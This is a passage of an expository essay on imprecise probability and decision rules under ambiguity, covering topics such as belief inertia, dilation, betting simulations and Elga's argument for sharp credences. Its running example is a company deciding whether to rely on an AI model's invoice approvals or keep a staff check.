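Critics usually complain that maximality and E-admissibility leave the company undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an advantage, because being undecided is different from being indifferent. Suppose the model's supplier offered a rebate of $1 an invoice, so that relying on the model was worth between −$9 and $9. An indifferent company would take the dollar and switch, but an undecided one could reasonably remain undecided. Bradley compares such rules to advice for a vegetarian reading a menu. Ruling out every dish with meat is sound advice,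 even though it doesn't settle which of the other dishes to order.

The company still has to act, and it can use a second rule to choose among the remaining options. Levi allowed for such further steps, including comparing the options by their worst possible results, which would favour the staff check here. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines two of the rules in a similar way. It calls a choice objectively rational if the chosen option does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's. Neither relying nor checking is objectively rational for the company, but checking is subjectively rational. Managers who used these terms could tell their staff that the evidence does not show which option is better and that they chose to check out of caution.

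Sequences of choices also cause problems for these rules, and Adam Elga uses them to argue that rational people should not have interval estimates at all.

### Wider sets for higher stakes

All the rules above use the same set of probabilities for every decision. The economist Brian Hill thinks this is a mistake. Someone who knows nothing about the colours in an urn has a set running from 0 to 1, and under the worst-case rule would be just as cautious about a $1 bet as about a $1 billion bet. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018), Hill proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confident a person should be in a belief before using it.

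Hill proposes replacing the single set of probabilities with several nested sets. A narrow set contains only the probabilities the person finds most credible. A wider set excludes fewer possibilities, so the person can be more confident in any conclusion that holds for every probability in it. Hill's "cautiousness coefficient" assigns a set to each decision according to its stakes. The person then applies an ordinary rule, such as the worst-case rule or maximality, to that set.

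Suppose the company's testers think the model's reliability is probably 0.96 to 0.97, are fairly confident that it is 0.94 to 0.98, and are very confident that it is 0.90 to 0.99. Combined with the worst-case rule, Hill's proposal could work like this:

| Decision | Set of reliabilities | Lowest value per invoice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a trial on 100 invoices | 0.96 to 0.97 | gain of $2 | rely on the model |
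| one month's invoices | 0.94 to 0.98 | loss of $2 | keep the staff check |
| a year's invoices | 0.90 to 0.99 | loss of $10 | keep the staff check |

This addresses much of the objection that the worst-case rule is too cautious. It also divides the work sensibly. The testers can report the sets without knowing how the company will use the model, and the managers decide how much confidence each use requires.

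A person who follows the proposal will accept different odds at different stakes. Hill considers an urn of 100 balls, at least 10 of them black. Someone might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million if a black ball is drawn, but more than 10 cents for one that pays $1. In standard theories of betting, the odds a person accepts do not depend on the size of the bet. Hill sees no reason why rationality should require this, and shows that varying the odds with the stakes does not expose a person to a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

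The harder problem is deciding what counts as one decision. Each invoice puts only $10 or $190 at stake, so if the company considered invoices one at a time, it could use the narrowest set and rely on the model for all of them. If it considered the whole year at once, it would use the widest set and check them all. Considering the whole year is safer because the same unknown reliability affects every invoice, so the stakes should be those of the whole policy.

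### Worst-case choice from a prediction set

A person can also apply worst-case reasoning to a single answer by using a prediction set, which lists what could be true of that answer. Suppose the company gets a set for each approval that contains "correct", "wrong", or both. If the set contains only "correct", the worst result of approving is a $10 gain, so the company approves. If it contains both, the worst result is a $190 loss, so staff check the invoice.

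Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that this procedure is the best one for someone who wants the highest payoff they can count on with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. In finance, this payoff is called the value at risk. The paper has two main results:

- If a person knows only that the lists contain the truth with the chosen probability, then choosing by the worst case on each list gives the best guarantee against all the situations consistent with that knowledge. The chosen probability must be above one half.
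- Even someone who knew all the true probabilities could do no better than worst-case choice from suitably designed lists. Reducing the probabilities to a list therefore costs this person nothing.

Simeone gives a short proof for a single case. If the list contains the truth 95 per cent of the time, then worst-case choice pays at least the worst payoff on the list at least 95 per cent of the time. Conversely, suppose the best action guarantees a certain payoff 95 per cent of the time. The list of every answer for which that action pays at least that much then contains the truth at least 95 per cent of the time, and the action's worst payoff on the list is the guaranteed one.

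The lists have to suit the decision. When the guarantee is an average over all cases, the method can allow more misses where a longer list would force a burdensome precaution, and fewer where a longer list would not change the action. Kiyani and colleagues also provide an algorithm that builds such lists from any model's probabilities. Its guarantee requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, as in ordinary conformal prediction. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it achieved higher utility than earlier methods at the same level of safety.

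Value at risk ignores how large the losses are in cases outside the chosen probability level. If an approval is 93 per cent likely to be correct, the company has at least a 90 per cent chance of gaining $10, so a person who chose a 90 per cent level would approve. But the approval loses $4 on average. Value at risk and the average outcome lead to the same decisions if the company chooses 95 per cent, its reliance threshold, because it then approves exactly those invoices that are at least 95 per cent likely to be correct.

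That agreement requires a guarantee for each invoice, but conformal prediction provides only an average one. If half the lists contain both answers and the other half contain only "correct", the second half could be wrong 10 per cent of the time while 95 per cent of all lists still contained the right answer. The company would then lose an average of $10 on each invoice it approved. It needs a guarantee that covers the invoices it approves. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses guarantees tied to the action taken.

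### Acting on a partly calibrated forecast

The company may prefer to use the model's confidence figures directly. If these were calibrated at every level, trusting them would have at least as high an expected value as any other policy based on them. But full calibration is hard to achieve, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes.

In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for acting on a forecast that has passed only some tests of calibration. The person considers every pattern of true probabilities consistent with those tests and chooses the policy whose expected value is highest under the worst of them. Under this rule, a person ignores a forecast that has passed no tests and chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome, but completely trusts a forecast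 that has passed every test.

Suppose the company has checked calibration only for the whole group of approvals marked between 90 and 99 per cent, and found that the average confidence and the share that were correct were both 94 per cent. In the worst case, the differences in confidence within the group mean nothing, and every invoice in it has a 94 per cent chance of being correct. The company should therefore check them all, including those marked 99 per cent.

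It is much better to group approvals by the action they lead to, because the company then has only two groups to test instead of one for every level of confidence. It puts approvals marked 95 per cent or more in one group and the rest in the other, then tests whether the average confidence in each group matches the share that were correct. If it does, the forecast is decision calibrated, and Kiyani and colleagues prove that trusting it then gives the best worst-case result.

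Trusting the forecast may still not be the best policy. Suppose half the approvals in the first group are marked 96 per cent, and 94 per cent of those are correct, while the other half are marked 98 per cent, and all of those are correct. Overall, 97 per cent are correct, which matches the average forecast, and the company gains $4 an invoice. It would gain more by checking the approvals marked 96 per cent, but testing the group as a whole cannot reveal this.

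The researchers also measured how much a decision-maker loses by being cautious when a forecast is not decision calibrated. They trained small neural networks to predict Californian house prices and bicycle hire, and compared trusting the forecasts with following the worst-case policy. The "worst conditions" are those that would most harm a person who trusts the forecast while still being consistent with its partial calibration.

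| Data and conditions | Average payoff from trusting the forecast | Average payoff from the worst-case policy |
|---|---|---|
| bicycles, normal | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| bicycles, worst | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| houses, normal | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| houses, worst | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Caution reduced the payoff by about 2 per cent for bicycles and 4 per cent for houses in normal conditions, and raised it by about 5 and 7 per cent in the worst conditions. These differences are small and come from two simple problems. The forecasts also remained as well calibrated in the worst conditions as before, whereas a change of suppliers might make them less so.

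## What goes wrong when the interval is wide

Decision rules such as maximality take the interval as given. When evidence is scarce, an interval that includes everything the evidence allows can be very wide. The company may then get no guidance from its analysis, and new evidence may leave the interval unchanged or even widen it. In simulated betting, players with wide intervals have also earned less than a player with a single probability.

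### When every option stays open

Under maximality, the company is undecided whenever its interval extends to both sides of the threshold. How wide the interval can be before this happens therefore depends on the threshold.

Take the kind of set that the company used for its test results, with a fixed prior weight w and any prior mean from 0 to 1. Suppose the model gets a share g of n test invoices right. The mean reliability after the test then runs from gn/(w + n) to (gn + w)/(w + n). If W is the width of this range, w/(w + n), the lower end is g(1 − W). It reaches a threshold t only if

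W ≤ 1 − t/g.

If the model gets 96 per cent of the test invoices right, the company can rely on it at a threshold of 0.95 only if the interval is no wider than about 0.01. At a threshold of 0.50, an interval 0.48 wide would be narrow enough. The next table shows approximately how many tests are needed to decide whether to rely on the model at 0.95.

| Share of test invoices right | Prior weight 20 | Prior weight 100 | Prior weight 1,000 | Choice once settled |
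|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 380 | 1,900 | 19,000 | rely on the model |
| 99% | 475 | 2,375 | 23,750 | rely on the model |
| 96% | 1,900 | 9,500 | 95,000 | rely on the model |
| 90% | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | keep the staff check |

Accepting a good model takes far more tests than rejecting a bad one. With a weight of 20, the most pessimistic prior counts as 20 mistakes, and at this threshold each mistake takes 19 correct answers to offset. The most optimistic prior counts as 20 correct answers, which a single mistake roughly cancels. So when the threshold is high and the set of priors is wide, the models the company remains undecided about will mostly be ones that are good enough to use.

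Adding compromises does not help. If the company can approve any share of its invoices unchecked, maximality allows every share from none to all.

An undecided company will probably carry on as before, so its choice depends on habit. If its staff check every invoice now, they will keep doing so, but a company with the same evidence that already relied on the model could keep relying on it.

*Should you go with your best guess?* considers a more serious case, in which people's estimates of their long-term effects on the world are so indeterminate that they may have no idea which actions are better for the distant future. It still argues against always settling on a precise probability. Indecision may accurately reflect the evidence, but the company can at least collect more.

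### Belief inertia

More evidence narrows the interval only if the priors in the set respond to it. After 95 successes in 100 tests, the range of the mean reliability depends on the largest prior weight that the company allows:

| Largest prior weight | Mean reliability after the test |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.792 to 0.958 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 to 0.995 |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.0001 to above 0.9999 |
| no limit | 0 to 1 |

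With no limit, the interval is 0 to 1 both before and after the test. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and it happens even when every result is the same. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) describe someone who starts with every prior of this kind, sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row, and still has an interval of 0 to 1 for heads on the next toss.

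The interval stays wide because some priors in the set respond too little to evidence, not because it starts wide. A set with a weight of 20 also starts at 0 to 1, but its interval narrows as evidence comes in. A set that starts at 0.1 to 0.9 never narrows if the priors giving those two probabilities don't change with evidence.

The usual argument for sets of probabilities makes it hard for the company to justify leaving out stubborn priors. The philosopher James Joyce argued that a person's set should contain every probability function compatible with the evidence, because picking one of them would be arbitrary. Before any testing, the company has no evidence against a prior with a mean of 0.3 and a weight of a million, so by this argument its set should include that prior. Joyce recognised that his approach makes it impossible to learn about a coin of unknown bias, and was willing to accept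 this.

Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem affects almost all of a person's beliefs, because someone who starts with little evidence must include nearly every prior in their starting set. Excluding only the priors that are completely certain does not solve the problem, because the interval still widens toward the full range from 0 to 1 as the limit rises, even though every weight in the table is finite.

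Some defenders of sets, including Peter Walley and Susanna Rinard, have suggested avoiding intervals of 0 to 1. Peden's *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* (2024) describes the problem this creates for anyone who wants beliefs to reflect only the evidence. Suppose the company starts at 0.01 to 0.99. The evidence does not favour 0.01 over 0.001, so the limits are arbitrary. The limits can also commit the company to strong opinions about long runs. If the set contains beta priors with a weight of 100 and means from 0.01 to 0.99, even the most optimistic prior gives only about one chance in 1,000 that the model gets all of its first 100,000 invoices right, so the company would be nearly certain, before any testing, that the model is not perfect.

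Vallinder concludes that people who want to learn must accept that their choice of a set of priors is largely subjective. This removes much of the advantage over a single prior, since the complaint against single priors was that they were arbitrary. The company still gains something, because it has to defend only a limit on the weight, not a full distribution. It can also check whether a different limit would change its choice.

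Philosophers disagree about how serious inertia is. Bradley, in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia is also bad because it could make a person's beliefs depend on whether they thought of a possibility before or after seeing the evidence. For example, two companies with the same test results could end up with different intervals because one thought of evaluation awareness before the test and the other only afterwards.

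### Dilation

New evidence can also make an interval wider, which is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White gave a well-known example in 2010. Someone has no idea whether a certain claim is true, so their interval for it is 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer paints over a fair coin to hide which side is heads, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

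Let x be the probability of the claim. The coin shows the claim if the claim is true and the coin lands heads, which has probability x/2, or if the claim is false and the coin lands tails, which has probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so the probability of heads, given that the coin shows the claim, is

(x/2) / (1/2) = x.

The probability of heads was exactly one half before the toss. Now it could be anything from 0 to 1, because x could be. If the coin had shown the denial, the probability of heads would be 1 − x, which also ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval widens whichever side the coin shows.

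White took this as an objection to sets of probabilities. The person knows that the coin is fair, and seeing a painted face does not seem to be evidence about whether it landed heads. Under the worst-case rule, the person would pay up to 50 cents before the toss for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads. After seeing either face, they would pay nothing for it.

Something similar could happen to the company. Suppose it knows that the model's approvals are right with probability 0.96, and it adds a second AI system that confirms or disputes each one. The second system judges approvals correctly with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and its mistakes are independent of the model's. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that an approval is right:

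| Second system's verdict | If it is right 40% of the time | If it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| confirms the approval | 0.941 | 0.995 |
| disputes the approval | 0.973 | 0.727 |

Before adding the second system, the company could rely on every approval and gain $2 an invoice. With the second system, both intervals contain the threshold of 0.95, so either verdict leaves the company undecided. Under the worst-case rule, it would send every invoice to its staff and forgo that gain.

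Defenders of sets, including Joyce, reply that a wide interval is the right response in White's example. Once the coin lands with the claim facing up, it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so the two must have the same probability. Keeping heads at one half would mean giving the claim a probability of one half too. Anyone could then get a precise probability for any claim by tossing a coin, although the toss provides no evidence about the claim.

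Another reply is that a wider interval does not always mean a person knows less. Peden and colleagues note that Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, who defend sets, reject the idea that width measures ambiguity. The second system's verdicts are useful at both ends of its range, but the company does not know which way to use them. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, the company should rely only on confirmed approvals, and would gain $7.88 an invoice. If it is right 40 per cent of the time, the company should rely only on disputed ones, and would gain $2.72.

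As in the earlier example of the die and the coin, the company could avoid the loss by choosing a policy beforehand and keeping to it. Relying only on confirmed approvals could lose 72 cents an invoice, and relying only on disputed ones could lose $5.88. Ignoring the second system gains $2 whatever its accuracy, so it is the best policy under the worst-case rule. Testing the second system would be better still. If tests showed that it was right at least half the time, the probability that a confirmed approval was correct would be at least 0.96, and the company could rely on all confirmed approvals.

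Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, offers a more general answer to both inertia and cases where people can foresee that their opinions will change in this way. Moss proposes constraining the set as a whole instead of only its individual members.

### The ambiguity dilemma

These objections concern what a rational person should believe. *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024) instead measures how well different methods do in simulated bets. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, explain how the experiment works:

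1. A computer chooses a coin with a probability of heads of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The players, which are also programs, do not know which.
2. In each game, every player sees four new tosses and can then bet on the next one.
3. The computer draws a random price δ between 0 and 1. A bet on heads gains 1 − δ or loses δ, and a bet on tails gains δ or loses 1 − δ. A player can also abstain, which pays nothing.
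4. Players remember all earlier tosses. A test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, and all players face the same tosses and prices.

If the probability of heads is p, a bet on heads at price δ is worth p − δ on average, so the price works like a reliance threshold that changes with every game.

One player has a single flat prior and chooses the option with the highest expected value. The others have sets of priors, some favouring heads and some tails, and use nine different decision rules. The single-prior player earned more on average than any of the others. Its lead was clearest when the coin strongly favoured one side. With other coins, some of the others matched it, but none did better.

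The single-prior player was also better at avoiding net losses, although people often recommend intervals as the cautious choice. An interval player that abstains early avoids some losing bets but also misses winning ones, so it has no winnings to offset later losses.

Peden and colleagues work through one game that shows how an interval player goes wrong. The coin's true probability of heads is 0.9, it has landed heads in eight of nine tosses, and the price is 0.70. The single-prior player estimates the probability of heads at 9/11, or 0.82, and correctly bets on heads. The interval player's priors have a weight of 100 and means from 0.01 to 0.99, so its interval still runs from 0.08 to 0.98 after the nine tosses. It follows a Hurwicz rule with a weight of one quarter on the worst case, the most successful rule for interval players in these experiments. Because the interval extends much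 further below the price than above it, the player bets on tails and loses 0.20 on average.

### The Dempster-Shafer version

Dempster-Shafer theory could do better, because Dempster's rule can give narrower intervals from the same evidence. Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024) tested this with the same kind of game in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, and ran 1,000 tests for each coin. The Dempster-Shafer players began with a Belief of 0.01 in heads and a Plausibility of 0.99, to match the interval players.

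After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the interval players had a range of 0.200 to 0.984 for the probability of heads, and the Dempster-Shafer players had 0.206 to 0.976. The difference was too small to affect their earnings noticeably. It was small partly because the researchers calculated the masses for the evidence with the same weight of 100 that slowed the interval players down.

The study also reports how often each player chose each option. These are averages per 1,000 games for the coin with a 0.9 probability of heads:

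| Player | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| single flat prior | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| interval, Hurwicz rule | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| interval, minimax regret | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| interval, worst-case rule | 830 | 93 | 77 |

Someone who knew the coin's true probability would bet on heads whenever the price was below 0.9, or about 900 times. The single-prior player came very close to this. Under the worst-case rule, the interval player abstained whenever the price fell inside its interval, mostly in the early games. Its interval narrowed from 0.94 wide at the first bet to about 0.02 by the last.

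This study's results on net losses are more favorable to intervals. Players using minimax regret, or a Hurwicz rule with a weight of three quarters on the worst case, did almost as well as the single-prior player. The players that did worst by far rejected an option only if its highest expected value was below another option's lowest, and picked at random from the rest. This condition for rejection is stricter than maximality's, so it leaves even more options open. While their intervals were wide, these players often bet on the less likely side.

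The results depend heavily on the prior weight. The flat prior has a weight of 2, while the interval players' priors have a weight of 100. An interval player with the same starting interval, 0.01 to 0.99, but a weight of 2 would have an interval of 0.890 to 0.962 after 24 heads in 25 tosses. At a price of 0.55, it would bet on heads under every rule in the study, whereas with a weight of 100 it would abstain under some rules and bet on tails under one.

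Radzvilas and colleagues argue that faster learning requires a set of priors that represents the initial ambiguity less well. But the set of lighter priors starts with the same interval for the next toss as the heavier set, so the trade-off is less strict than they suggest, at least for that toss. The lighter set does react strongly to very little evidence, because a single head would raise the lower end of its interval from 0.01 to 0.34. The experiments are therefore better evidence against heavy priors than against intervals in general.

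### Alpha Cut

Another response is to update the set of priors differently. Ordinary updating drops a prior only if it gave the evidence a probability of zero. Alpha Cut also drops priors that predicted the evidence badly. It finds the highest probability that any prior in the set gave the evidence, and removes every prior that gave it less than α times that probability, where α is a number between 0 and 1.

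Alpha Cut can overcome inertia even when ordinary updating changes none of the priors in the set. Suppose each prior in the company's set assigns probability 1 to a single reliability, and the set covers every value from 0 to 1. Ordinary updating would leave the interval at 0 to 1, because no prior would change its value. After 95 successes in 100 tests, Alpha Cut with α = 0.75 would keep only the reliabilities from about 0.932 to 0.965.

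Peden and colleagues tested Alpha Cut in the betting game and found no significant improvement over ordinary interval players. They also describe several other problems:

- After a single head, the player drops every prior that gave heads a probability below about 0.74. It therefore rules out a fair coin because of one toss.
- After 200 heads in a row, a player that started at 0 to 1 has an interval of 0.75 to 1, the same as after the first head.
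- After three heads and one tail, the player gives heads a lower probability of 0.74 and tails one of 0.72. If tickets paying $1 cost 60 cents each, it buys one on heads and one on tails, paying $1.20 for a certain $1.

The second and third problems come from how the simulation implements Alpha Cut. Peden and colleagues define Alpha Cut by how well each prior predicted the evidence. Their simulated player instead takes heads and tails separately and raises the lower probability of each to at least 75 per cent of its upper probability, so the two lower probabilities can add up to more than 1. If the player cut the set once, using all the tosses so far, both outcomes would share one set and it could not make this losing purchase. With the set of certain priors, 200 heads would leave an interval of about 0.9986 to 1. The poor earnings in the simulation are therefore weak evidence against Alpha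 Cut as its supporters define it.

The objection about the single head applies to both versions. A lower α would avoid it, but would also make the player learn more slowly.

### Calibration

Peden and colleagues prefer a method called Calibration, based on the work of the philosophers Henry Kyburg and Jon Williamson. It is different from the calibration of a model's confidence figures. In the betting game, Calibration does not use priors. The player starts with the interval 0 to 1 and then uses a confidence interval calculated from the tosses so far, so the method avoids inertia. After 292 heads in a row, the interval is 0.995 to 1.

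With the same Hurwicz rule as before, a Calibration player matched the single-prior player's earnings, which no other interval method in these experiments did. But it had to use a confidence level as low as 50 per cent, far below what scientists normally use. An earlier study, *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2023), found that Calibration matches the single-prior player only with particular confidence levels and decision rules.

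A 50 per cent interval is narrow because it can miss the true value up to half the time. Even so, for 95 successes in 100 tests it runs from about 0.927 to 0.966, which would leave the company undecided. Calibration and Alpha Cut also share a theoretical weakness. A person who updates by either method can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money overall, unless they take their earlier bets into account.

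### How far the simulations apply

The experiments show only that one particular single prior does well. Radzvilas and colleagues point out that a player with a strongly biased single prior could do much worse than the interval players.

They also suggest that the single-prior player would lose money early on if it could bet on the total number of heads in a test, because it would strongly expect about 2,500 in 5,000 tosses. They are mistaken, because under a flat prior every total from 0 to 5,000 is equally likely.

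The game's prices are random, whereas the company faces a threshold of 0.95 on every invoice. Most of the prices are far from the coin's true probability, so a rough estimate is usually good enough in the game. With a flat prior, the company would start relying on the model after 19 correct invoices in a row, and a model that was right only 93 per cent of the time would get 19 in a row right about one time in four. The simulated players also see every toss, whatever they choose. If the company stopped checking invoices, it might not find out about the mistakes that would correct its estimate.

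The most important limitation is that the players know every toss comes from the coin they are betting on. The company cannot assume that test results will carry over to real invoices, because a model may behave differently in use. Suppose the model is right 97 per cent of the time in tests but only 93 per cent in use. After 5,000 tests, the player with a flat prior would put its reliability at about 0.97, and the interval player with a weight of 100 would put it between 0.951 and 0.970. Both would rely on the model and lose $4 an invoice.

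A wide set of priors therefore gives no lasting protection against this kind of error. The company would still need to allow for differences between tests and use. An allowance of four percentage points either way would widen the interval player's range to about 0.91 to 1, which contains the threshold however many tests the company runs. The interval should stay this wide, though it may look like belief inertia, because the tests provide no information about the difference between tests and use.

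## Whether to settle on a single number anyway

In the betting simulations, the player with a single probability earned the most. A company whose interval contains the threshold still has to decide what to do with each invoice, so it may be tempted to pick one number and act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person must settle on a single number. Some hold that a perfectly rational person has one exact probability for every claim. Others require only that people act as though they had one, as Savage's axioms do. Defenders of intervals reject both requirements, at least when there is little evidence.

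Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the best-known recent argument for exact probabilities. On Elga's view, two rational people with the same evidence may have different probabilities, as long as each person's is exact. So even if Elga is right, one manager could put the model's reliability at 0.94 and another at 0.96, and the company could not use the argument to choose between them.

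### Elga's two bets

Suppose someone is about to offer a person two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other.

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value if H has probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept bet A only | lose $10 | win $15 | 15 − 25p |
| accept bet B only | win $15 | lose $10 | 25p − 10 |
| accept both | win $5 | win $5 | 5 |
| refuse both | $0 | $0 | 0 |

The person knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money, and will not change their opinion of H in between. Refusing both bets leaves them $5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not H is true. Elga thinks any perfectly rational person would accept at least one, but admits he has no further argument for this.

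A person with a single probability p for H always accepts at least one of the two bets. Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, bet B is worth taking if p is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But if a person's interval for H is 0.1 to 0.8, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Under maximality or E-admissibility, this person may refuse each bet when it is offered, and so may refuse both. Under the worst-case rule, it seems they must refuse both.

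The company could make the same mistake if two departments decided separately. Suppose again that the probability of bad training is between 1 and 30 per cent. The operations department decides whether to rely on the model for 10,000 invoices. Relying on it gains $90,000 if training went well and loses $700,000 if it went badly. The finance department decides whether to buy a contract that costs $40,000 and pays $750,000 if an audit finds that training went badly. Relying on the model loses $147,000 on average if the probability is 30 per cent, and the contract loses $32,500 on average if it is 1 per cent. Two cautious departments would therefore reject the model and the contract, although accepting both would gain the company $50,000 if training went well and $10,000 if it went badly.

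### Elga's objections to possible repairs

One repair is to act on the midpoint of the interval. A person whose probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. Elga objects that evidence too thin to support a probability of exactly 0.45 is also too thin to support a price of exactly $45.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, adds another problem that Sarah Moss had pointed out. People who follow the midpoint rule may not even bet like someone with a single probability. Suppose an invoice belongs to one of three purchase orders and the company has no idea which. The interval for each order is 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5. If a ticket on each order pays $100 when the invoice belongs to that order, someone who valued the tickets separately would pay up to $50 for each. They would then pay up to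 $150 for all three, although exactly one will pay $100.

Another repair is to let a person's choices narrow their interval. Refusing bet A could narrow it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the person would then have to accept bet B. Elga replies that such a choice is not evidence. Under this proposal, someone unsure about the weather would have to become confident of rain on putting on a poncho, and of a dry day on putting on a suede jacket.

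A person could instead keep their opinion and plan to accept bet B if they refuse bet A. Or they could accept that each refusal is reasonable but count refusing both as irrational. Elga answers both proposals with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, Sally has refused bet A and is considering bet B. In the other, nobody ever offered her bet A. Accepting bet B has the same consequences in both situations, and so does refusing it. Elga concludes that rationality can't require Sally to accept bet B in one situation and leave it optional in the other. If Sally doesn't mind breaking a plan, a rule against doing so has no force.

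This seems right about Sally's second choice on its own, but her first may be the mistake. Someone who refuses bet A without being sure of accepting bet B can foresee that they might end up with nothing. Elga also sets aside a group of philosophers who defend keeping to plans because people who do so get more of what they want.

In a 2026 forum discussion that shares the title of Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, one commenter argues that a person who knows about both bets has a single choice among four options, and can rule out refusing both because accepting both is better. This reasoning works for anyone who can settle both choices at the start, as the company could by giving one manager authority over the model and the contract. Elga's bettor can't, and has to predict the second choice before making the first.

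### Looking ahead to the second bet

People who follow the worst-case rule and look ahead will accept both bets in this example. If they accept bet A, they will accept bet B too, because the two together guarantee $5 while bet A alone could be worth −$5. If they refuse bet A, they will also refuse bet B and end up with nothing. Their first decision is therefore between $5 and $0, so they accept bet A.

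Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a person following this rule accepts at least one of the bets, whatever their interval for H. The proof assumes that the person knows their own opinions and is certain that they will keep those opinions, remember their first choice and make the second rationally. In his errata, Elga accepts that the original argument does not work against the worst-case rule, and credits Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the same point. But he notes that the rule can still lead people to pay to avoid relevant information, as the company would to avoid the second AI system's verdicts.

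Looking ahead helps less under the more permissive rules. Suppose a person's set includes one probability function on which H is certainly true and one on which it is certainly false. Suppose they also think they are equally likely to accept or refuse bet B, whatever they do about bet A. If H is true, accepting bet A is worth −$2.50 on average and refusing it is worth $7.50. If H is false, bet B is certain to lose. As Chandler shows, E-admissibility and maximality therefore allow the person to refuse bet A and then refuse bet B as well.

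Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud have each proposed a rule under which a person should not refuse both bets. Moss's rule is to act on one member of the set at a time and rarely switch to another. Rinard's rule counts a pair of choices as definitely wrong if no member of the set supports it. Sud's rule is to avoid any first step that could begin a sequence that no member ranks best.

Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, argues that these rules fail elsewhere for the same reason that they succeed here. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, puts it back and draws again. A person chooses between betting on red and betting on black for the first draw, and between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" for the second. People usually prefer red and then "black or yellow". No single probability fits both preferences, so none of the three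 rules can justify them. Someone who gives black a probability of exactly 1/3 is indifferent in both choices and could happen to pick these bets. But they would switch to black if its prize were slightly larger, while someone who prefers known odds might stay with red.

The worst-case rule is the only one Bradley compares that both forbids refusing both of Elga's bets and supports Ellsberg's preferences. A defender of intervals who dislikes that rule can give up one of these aims. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about rationality and that people whose probabilities are intervals can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a rule can be legitimate even if it permits refusing both bets.

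The encyclopedia adds that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that people can always rank any two goods. A company undecided between relying on the model and using the staff check could, for instance, switch from the model with a rebate of $1 an invoice to the staff check, and later switch from the check to the model without the rebate. Neither change looks like a mistake, but together they cost the company $1 an invoice.

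Elga's bets are therefore a good reason to consider related choices together, but a much weaker reason to settle on a single probability, because the company can avoid the loss without one.

### What a single number adds to the evidence

The argument for intervals is that a single number often contains information that the evidence does not. Elga, who goes on to argue against intervals, gives a good example in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The probability that the next object is toothpaste could be 18, 54 or 91 per cent, and nothing about the situation favours any one of these. A faster brain or a better computer would not help, because the problem is the evidence. James Joyce, whose argument for sets of probabilities Elga quotes, thinks the spread of values should reflect how indefinite the evidence is.

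The information that a single number adds is sometimes easy to identify. In the earlier example of reading amounts and matching purchase orders, the evidence allowed any probability from 0.93 to 0.96 that the model got both right. Multiplying the probabilities for the two steps gives 0.931, but this assumes that the two kinds of mistake are independent. Any other single figure also assumes something about how often the two kinds of mistake occur together, which the company has never measured.

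Chandler makes a related argument about describing the same thing with different quantities. As with the logarithmic scale earlier, changing the description can reverse the company's choice. An error rate of 1 to 10 per cent is the same as one mistake in every 10 to 100 invoices. If the company treats every number of invoices per mistake in that range as equally likely, the average error rate is about 2.6 per cent, and relying on the model gains about $4.88 an invoice instead of losing $1. Someone who knows only the range has no reason to prefer either description. The company can avoid choosing between them by using the set of all distributions over the range.

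Some Bayesians reply that a prior describes a person's state of knowledge, including their ignorance, so it does not need evidence to justify it. A person can also give a single probability for the next invoice without claiming to know the model's reliability. They may have a very wide distribution over r whose average is 0.945.

This answers the charge that people with single probabilities must be overconfident about the model, but it does not explain why they should have that distribution rather than one with an average of 0.955, which would reverse the company's choice. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the encyclopedia quotes, calls this false precision. If someone names 0.8 only because they have to name a number, their answer does not show that they had a reason to choose 0.8.

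### Whether the ends of an interval are any better

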